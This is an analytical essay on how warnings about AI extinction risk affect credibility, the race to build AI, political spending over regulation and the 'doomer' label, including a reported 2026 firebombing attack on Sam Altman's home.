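If the warner is right, the chance of five quiet years is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If there is no risk, it is 100%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the listener's new confidence in the warner:

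(0.5 × 0.59) ÷ (0.5 × 0.59 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.37

So the listener's confidence in the warner should fall from 50% to about 37%. Their estimate of the risk in the coming year falls from 5% to 3.7%, which is still a very high chance of disaster. Their confidence in the warner would drop below 5% only after 28 quiet years.

Other warnings lose more or less trust over the same five years, again starting from even odds:

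| Warning | Chance of five quiet years if the warner is right | Listener's confidence afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% chance of disaster within ten years, spread evenly | 95% | 49% |
| 10% chance every year | 59% | 37% |
| 90% chance within five years | 10% | 9% |
| Certain disaster within five years | 0% | 0% |

The first warning is close to one that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave in September 2026. Five quiet years would hardly count against it. That protects Hubinger's credibility, but his critics will have to wait a long time for evidence that he was wrong. The last warning is easy to test because one quiet period would refute it.

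Real listeners don't calculate like this. Someone who has heard for five years that AI might kill everyone may remember only that it didn't. The example also leaves out incidents short of disaster. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face killed nobody, but it was much more likely to happen if the warnings about loss of control were right than if there was no risk, so it should have raised a listener's trust in the people who gave them.

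False alarms can also make people ignore a good warning. OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 and then found no strong evidence of misuse. Anyone who remembered this had a reason to doubt Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview in 2026, yet outside tests largely confirmed that the model was unusually good at developing attacks. Polls don't show whether many people now take warnings less seriously because of false alarms. The share of Americans who told Gallup that AI did more harm than good fell between 2023 and 2025. False alarms could explain this, but people may also have got used to chatbots.

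Some campaigners have responded by giving up dates. Eliezer Yudkowsky once predicted very precisely how long superhuman AI would take, according to DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, a reprint of a New York Times profile from September 2025. He now dismisses both timelines and estimates of the probability of doom, saying, "Stop making up these numbers." His main claim is about what happens if somebody builds superintelligence, so years in which nobody builds it are not evidence against him. This is logically sound, but it gives sceptics few ways to check the claim before it is too late. When his interviewer asked about progress in understanding how models work inside, Yudkowsky compared it to asking a physicist whether recent discoveries had changed how rocks fall off cliffs.

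### Did the warnings speed up the race?

Some people who feared AI went on to build it. On 25 May 2015, four months after the Future of Life Institute's first letter, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI. He therefore thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first", and suggested a Manhattan Project for AI. The two men launched OpenAI that December. Their exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

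Fear of Google's DeepMind drove spending at OpenAI. The day after its launch, OpenAI raised its founding researchers' salaries by $100,000 each because Altman had heard that DeepMind was planning huge counter-offers. In February 2016, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be "really bad news" if it won. He told his colleagues to do whatever it took to hire the best people. A month earlier, an unnamed correspondent had warned Musk that OpenAI's plan to share its technology openly might make the world less safe.

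Altman also had an open letter in mind. In June 2015 he told Musk that "the regulation letter" should wait until the lab was under way, when more people might support it. He may have been right that politicians listen to people who build the technology, which is the reason Rishi Sunak gave in 2023 for taking the extinction warnings seriously. But waiting meant starting the lab before asking for constraints on it.

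In February 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", in a post reproduced by Smoking Robot (2023). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at a wide range of tasks.) Altman added that Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been "critical in the decision to start openai", whose launch Yudkowsky regards as a disaster for humanity. Altman had a reason to enjoy writing this, since Yudkowsky had been accusing people like him of endangering everyone.

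Other evidence supports part of Altman's account. According to DT Next, Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel in 2010, and Thiel became their first major backer. The profile's writer also regularly met employees of leading AI companies who had chosen their careers after reading Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, which teaches his style of reasoning. However, some of his influence came from enthusiasm for superhuman AI. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, writes that he at first wanted to bring it about sooner.

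None of this shows how much the warnings sped up the arrival of powerful AI. Google and Facebook were already spending so much before OpenAI's launch that Musk wanted to announce a $1 billion commitment, because $100 million would sound hopeless by comparison. Both companies had ordinary commercial reasons to invest in AI. The warnings may have affected who led the race more than how fast it moved. Researchers could learn more by asking a large sample of lab employees why they entered the field, but the answers couldn't establish what would have happened without the warnings.

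### How a prediction can make itself come true

A warning can also spread the belief that powerful AI is unavoidable. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) calls people "transformationalists" if they expect AI to match human intelligence soon and change society profoundly, whether they think it will save humanity or destroy it. "Strong" transformationalists consider the change certain, while "weak" ones consider it likely. Their opponents, the skeptics, doubt that AI will be so powerful or that anyone can forecast technology that far ahead.

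Fisher and Severini trace the strong view to the historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from the growth of coal output. Adams predicted in 1909 that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge added competition to the argument. He thought so much would depend on building superhuman machines first that people would do anything to achieve it.

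Fisher and Severini conclude that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors have come to believe that it is. They also think warnings can hide how much experts disagree. Less than two weeks after the 2023 extinction statement, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, described it as a call from "scientists and experts", without mentioning the experts who doubted that AI would transform society at all.

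Their study is a work of history and philosophy and did not measure whether any warning changed an investment. Events since its publication in January 2025 have favoured the transformationalists' view of how powerful AI would become, but they don't settle whether that belief also made companies hurry.

Altman's 2015 email fits their account closely. A person who fears AI has a reason to build it after believing three things:

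1. AI will be extremely powerful.
2. Somebody will build it whatever anyone does.
3. It will turn out better if the right people build it first.

Campaigners can answer by attacking the second and third beliefs. Those who call for a pause or for pacing are trying to show that people can control whether and when someone builds powerful AI. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject the third belief because they expect superintelligence to kill everyone no matter who builds it, so they see no advantage in building it first. Musk, by contrast, feared that DeepMind would rule the world, which a rival company could hope to prevent.

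Warnings that describe AI's power without giving any way to stop it, such as the 2023 extinction statement, are the most likely to speed up the AI race. Ursula von der Leyen quoted the statement that year, then offered AI start-ups time on Europe's supercomputers.

### Money against regulation

In August 2025 a group of investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are American political committees that can spend unlimited money on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Its supporters included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million*. The network's leaders said "a vast force" was trying to slow AI down and they would be the "counterforce". By April 2026 they had raised more than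 $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

The backers of Leading the Future had a more direct reason to fund it than the warnings about AI. Both OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had supported a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate had rejected earlier that year. Leading the Future also copied Fairshake, a super PAC that had spent heavily for the cryptocurrency industry in 2024, even though nobody had warned that cryptocurrency could cause human extinction. An industry that fears regulation will evidently pay for this kind of campaign without such warnings, though they may help it raise money by making its opponents look more extreme.

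The people warning about AI also had money behind them. Public First, a rival network with substantial backing from Anthropic, supported stricter rules. The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI regulation bill and was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that they spent $21.3 million on the race. Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) gives a slightly higher total, with $8.1 million spent against Bores and about $15 million for him. Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Bores later told The Intercept that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

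Both networks became much more cautious for the November elections. In late October Sledge calculated that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Observers told The Intercept that the networks had realised how angry people were about AI, especially about data centres and jobs. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

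Stan reported that most Republicans backed by either network lost. But Republicans generally did badly that night, so their defeats don't show that voters were punishing AI money. In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) had found that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reported that AI super PACs spent $79 million over the election cycle, most of it before November. In October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

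The main effect of this money may not show up in election results. A legislator who saw millions spent against Bores might quietly drop a bill, and that decision would not appear in any campaign filing.

### "Doomer" as a label

Opponents can easily attack people who give dramatic warnings by calling them "doomers". In November 2023, Fortune described a conflict between "accelerationists", who welcome rapid progress in AI, and "doomers", who fear that it will end humanity. By September 2025 the word "doomer" had become an insult in Washington, according to DT Next.

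The label "doomer" groups together people who want different things. Yudkowsky wants a worldwide halt, while many of the lab employees who signed the July 2026 statement only want the means to slow down if necessary. Calling them all doomers lets a politician reject the employees' request by mocking Yudkowsky's. Zvi Mowshowitz complained that opponents had used the 2023 pause letter in this way. Critch and Krueger had also feared that the subject would become politicised and that discussion of it would get worse. Democrats and Republicans now differ in some polls on AI's most serious risks, but nobody has shown that the label caused this.

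Campaigners could avoid the "doomer" label by not mentioning extinction, as in the July statement, but this offers limited protection. David Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering after it supported SB 53, which is mainly a transparency law. Researchers could measure the label's effect by showing people the same proposal with its supporters described as either "AI doomers" or "AI researchers".

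### Despair and violence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the clearest example of despair among campaigners. On 1 April 2022, its co-founder Yudkowsky announced that its new mission was "Death With Dignity" and put humanity's chance of survival at 0%. TIME (2023) reported that the announcement was not an April Fools' joke. MIRI did not match its employees' retirement savings because it expected AI to make ordinary retirement planning pointless.

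But Yudkowsky did not stay resigned. He began giving interviews in early 2023, and the response surprised him. "I expected to be a tiny voice shouting into the void," he told TIME, and when people listened, he did more. His case shows that despair can give way to action when other people respond. It is weak evidence about ordinary readers, who may put a frightening message out of their minds if they see nothing they can do about it. Psychological research on fear makes this plausible, but nobody has measured it for the letters on AI.

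The evidence on violence comes mainly from one attack. Authorities allege that early on 10 April 2026 a 20-year-old Texas man threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco, setting a gate on fire, and then threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. They said he had travelled to San Francisco to kill Altman (OPB, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*, 2026). The federal complaint says he had written about AI's danger to humanity and "our impending extinction". Nobody was hurt. San Francisco prosecutors charged him with attempted murder (Bloomberg Government, *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman*, 2026).

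The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reported that some people in Silicon Valley accused AI's critics of inspiring political violence. If the criminal complaint is accurate, the man accused of the attack shared the fear that the letters describe. That does not show where he got the fear, or whether he would have turned to violence over something else. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that new details about his mental health emerged at a hearing in July. One case cannot show that warnings make violence more common. But a warning that reaches a hundred million people could do serious harm even if only one of them reacted violently.

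Asked about this seven months before the attack, in an interview that DT Next reprinted, Yudkowsky said that doing too little about AI was a greater danger to humanity than doing too much. He thought it would be foolish to avoid discussing a threat to all life because somebody might twist similar words into a reason to do something stupid. That is a good argument against silence, but campaigners also choose how they word a warning. Yudkowsky proposed that governments enforce an agreement by destroying rogue data centres with airstrikes, and an angry reader could easily miss that he meant governments. Campaigners can describe the danger in full while condemning private violence and giving frightened people something lawful to do.
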